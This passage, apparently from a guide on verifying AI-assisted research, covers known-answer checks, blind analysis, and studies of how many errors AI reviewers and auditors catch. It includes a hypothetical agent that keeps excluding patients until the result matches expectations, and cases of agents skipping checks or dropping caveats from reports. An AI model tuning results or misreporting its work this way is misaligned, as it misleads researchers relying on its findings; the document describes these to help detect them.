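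A check can also be based on the same misunderstanding as the analysis. Suppose the protocol defines the benefit of treatment A as B's average minus A's, because a low score means less pain, but the agent calculates A's minus B's and gets +10. If the person setting the check copies the formula from the agent's plan, the expected answer is also +10 and the check passes. If they use the protocol's formula, the expected answer is −10 and the check fails, exposing the mistake.

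Finally, somebody may keep adjusting the analysis until the real result looks right. Suppose the researchers expect a difference of about 5, but the first analysis gives 2. The agent excludes patients who missed an appointment and gets 3. It then excludes patients over 80, gets 5 and stops. All three versions would pass the check with the invented patients, because none of them missed an appointment or is over 80.

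### Blind analysis

Blind analysis guards against this kind of adjustment by hiding the real result until the method is final. For example, someone can add a secret number, such as 7.3, to every real score in group A before the agent receives the data. If the true difference is 2, the agent sees 9.3 and cannot tell whether excluding a few patients has brought the result closer to the expected 5. Once the script is final, the same person subtracts the 7.3.

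The agent must not have access to the original scores, or it could work out the secret number. The change must also not alter the missing-data codes, since a 99 that became 106.3 would no longer count as missing. If the code rejects scores above a certain limit, the secret number must not raise any real score above that limit.

A blind analysis can still be wrong, as OPERA's was. It helps to run the known-answer check while the real result is hidden, so that seeing the answer they expected cannot make people less careful. If the check exposes a fault after the result is revealed, the paper should report what changed and when.

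### The black-plastic error

Another way to look for mistakes is to have a second AI system read the finished work. Interest in this grew after a 2024 study of black plastic household goods, some of which contained flame retardants from recycled electronics. The researchers estimated that kitchen utensils could expose a person to 34,700 nanograms a day of one of these chemicals, BDE-209, and compared this with a US reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight.

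For a 60 kg adult, the reference dose is 7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms a day, but the paper gave 42,000. This error made the estimated intake look like 83% of the reference dose instead of 8%. *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2024) corrected the figure in December 2024.

The mistake inspired The Black Spatula Project, an open initiative to find out how many errors language models can detect in scientific papers and how serious those errors are. Its founders thought even an AI reviewer could have caught such a simple mistake.

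The paper also contained a less obvious error. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) explained in a second correction, *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, that they had misinterpreted a formula from an earlier study of how flame retardants pass into hot cooking oil. The corrected intake was 7,900 nanograms a day, or about 2% of the reference dose. The team says neither error affects the main finding that the products contained the chemicals.

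A reader could find the first error with a calculator, but finding the second required checking the earlier study. A positive control might also have exposed the second error. The team could have put the earlier study's measurements into their version of the formula and compared the result with the published one.

### How many errors AI reviewers find

Researchers test AI reviewers by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers find. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, because they caught different ones. Running the same model three times did not uncover more errors.

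The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which leave no statement to contradict. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical. Detection rates ranged from about 1% to 81% and depended heavily on the instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the coding agent Claude Code found 29% of the errors with a one-sentence instruction to write a referee report, and 61% with detailed instructions.

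Even with those instructions, the agent skipped some of the checks available to it. It never downloaded the cited papers, though it could have, and it found only 27% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 47%. Skepthical had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models' training had covered that literature better. A laboratory that wants an AI reviewer to run a particular check should therefore make it a required step, not just provide the tool.

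These results come from models that are now several versions old. Writing on the Russian science site N + 1, Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that language models beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, and that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 99%. But a high detection rate is useful only if there are few false alarms, since a reviewer that objected to every sentence would find every error.

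### How often AI reviewers raise false alarms

The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In a separate set of 60 published papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%). The other 53 were false alarms, nearly one per paper.

Zubeldia and colleagues counted false alarms on papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The team judged those objections with the mathematics module of Skepthical, a system they had built themselves, so this part of the test was not independent.

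Published papers also contain real errors that nobody planted, which complicates the scoring. Abram points out that if a reviewer finds one, an automatic marker will count it as a false alarm. He adds that finding the error in a paper is a much easier task for a system than reviewing the paper, because the request to find it reveals that there is an error.

Reports from actual use are mixed. The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen papers in his field. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five. In November 2026, a widely shared audit using Claude Opus 5.5 turned up 872 alleged major errors in astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026) replies in *In defense of astrophysics* that many of these were the AI's own mistakes. An astrophysicist who examined some of the claims thought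 the first "error" was at most a generous description of a result the evidence supported.

Castillo-Ramirez checked each flag himself before announcing it. Anyone using an AI reviewer should do the same, or find a specialist who can.

### Auditing with the full research record

AI reviewers do far better when they can see how an agent reached its results. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report by DiscoveryAgent and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a number or removing a caveat. They did this five times with different selections. An auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol had to identify the altered claims using the saved record of the research.

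The auditor's average F1 score was 0.965. This score combines the errors found with the false alarms:

F1 = 2 × errors found / (2 × errors found + errors missed + false alarms)

With a score of 0.965, the auditor made roughly two mistakes in 50 judgements. These would be about two false alarms if it found all 25 altered claims, or about two missed claims if it raised no false alarms.

Without the research record, the score fell to 0.268, which by the same formula means the auditor found about four to eight of the 25 altered claims. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.67.

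The record also has to be well organised. A report by Kosmos inflated one figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary pointed to another file that held the correct value. All three auditors of a coding agent's report missed the removal of a warning that the agent had chosen and tested its model on the same data.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find 36 errors planted in a paper. The four who could question an audit agent found 3.5 each on average, about a tenth of the total, while the four with only the paper and the code found 0.25. The second group was not allowed to use any AI, so we can't tell from this test whether an ordinary chatbot would have helped as much as the audit agent.

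### What reading can and cannot replace

The audit with 25 altered claims tested whether a report matched the research record, not whether the research was right. If the code swaps groups A and B, −10 appears in both the record and the report, so an auditor that only compares the two will find no discrepancy.

An auditor that also reads the code may still notice the mistake. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from a common ancestor gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all those beginning with "CD" as one family. Audit agents helped expose this error. A negative control using two unrelated genes whose names both begin with "CD" could also have exposed it.

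Reading and known-answer checks catch different errors. An AI reader could have caught the black-plastic multiplication error, but a known-answer check on the code would have missed it if somebody had done the multiplication by hand. An AI reader given only the paper could not have known that the COPD trial's groups were reversed.

Before relying on an AI reader, a laboratory can test it like any other check. The laboratory should give it two copies of an analysis, one with a planted fault and one without, and ask for a review of each in the same words.

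### What the checks cost

Running an AI reviewer is cheap. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper, or $0.04 per error found. The commercial service Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper and $8.77 per error, though it found some errors that the other systems missed.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. The test cost $3 to run, but a person spending five minutes on each comment would need about 43 hours to check them all.

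Most of the work in a known-answer check is setting it up. Suppose setup takes two hours, one analysis in eight is wrong, and the check catches half of the wrong ones. Checking sixteen analyses would then take 32 hours and catch one of the two wrong results. This is worthwhile if a wrong result would take more than 32 hours to put right, as a retraction or a badly run trial easily could. If all sixteen analyses use the same script, the checks take much less time because you only have to make the invented files once.

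A test on a six-patient file takes seconds, so it can run after every change to the script. A slower test with thousands of simulated patients can wait until just before publication.

### When no known answer exists

Analysts can test an analysis on simulated data for which they know the correct result, even though they don't know it for the new experiment. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, describe how physicists simulate both the particles and the detector, then run the simulated data through the whole analysis. They warn that an inaccurate simulation can introduce its own errors. An agent should not write both the simulation and the analysis, because it may build the same wrong assumption into each.

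Another check changes the real data in a way whose effect is predictable. Adding 5 to every score in group A should raise the difference by 5, whatever the difference is. Doubling every score should double the difference, and reordering the patients should not change it. The table shows the results of these changes on the six invented patients, with correct code and with two of the earlier faults.

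| Change to the data | Correct code | Last patient in each group lost | Group labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to every score in A | 10 → 15 | 9 → 14 | −10 → −15 (wrong direction) |
| Double every score | 10 → 20 | 9 → 18 | −10 → −20 |
| Move A's last patient to the top | 10 → 10 | 9 → 11 (should not change) | −10 → −10 |

Each fault fails only one of the three tests, and doubling the scores exposes neither, so it is worth trying several changes.

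Some checks need only a fact about the data. Yan and colleagues' system, for example, checks a search term against the values in a column. If the agent looks for "United States" and a complete list of countries contains only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects the step. If the system has only part of the list, it lets the step run, because the term might appear further down.

A second team or a different AI model can also write the analysis again from the protocol without seeing the first version. If the results differ, at least one is wrong. Matching results can still both be wrong if they rest on the same misreading of an ambiguous sentence, so the protocol should include a small worked example with its answer.
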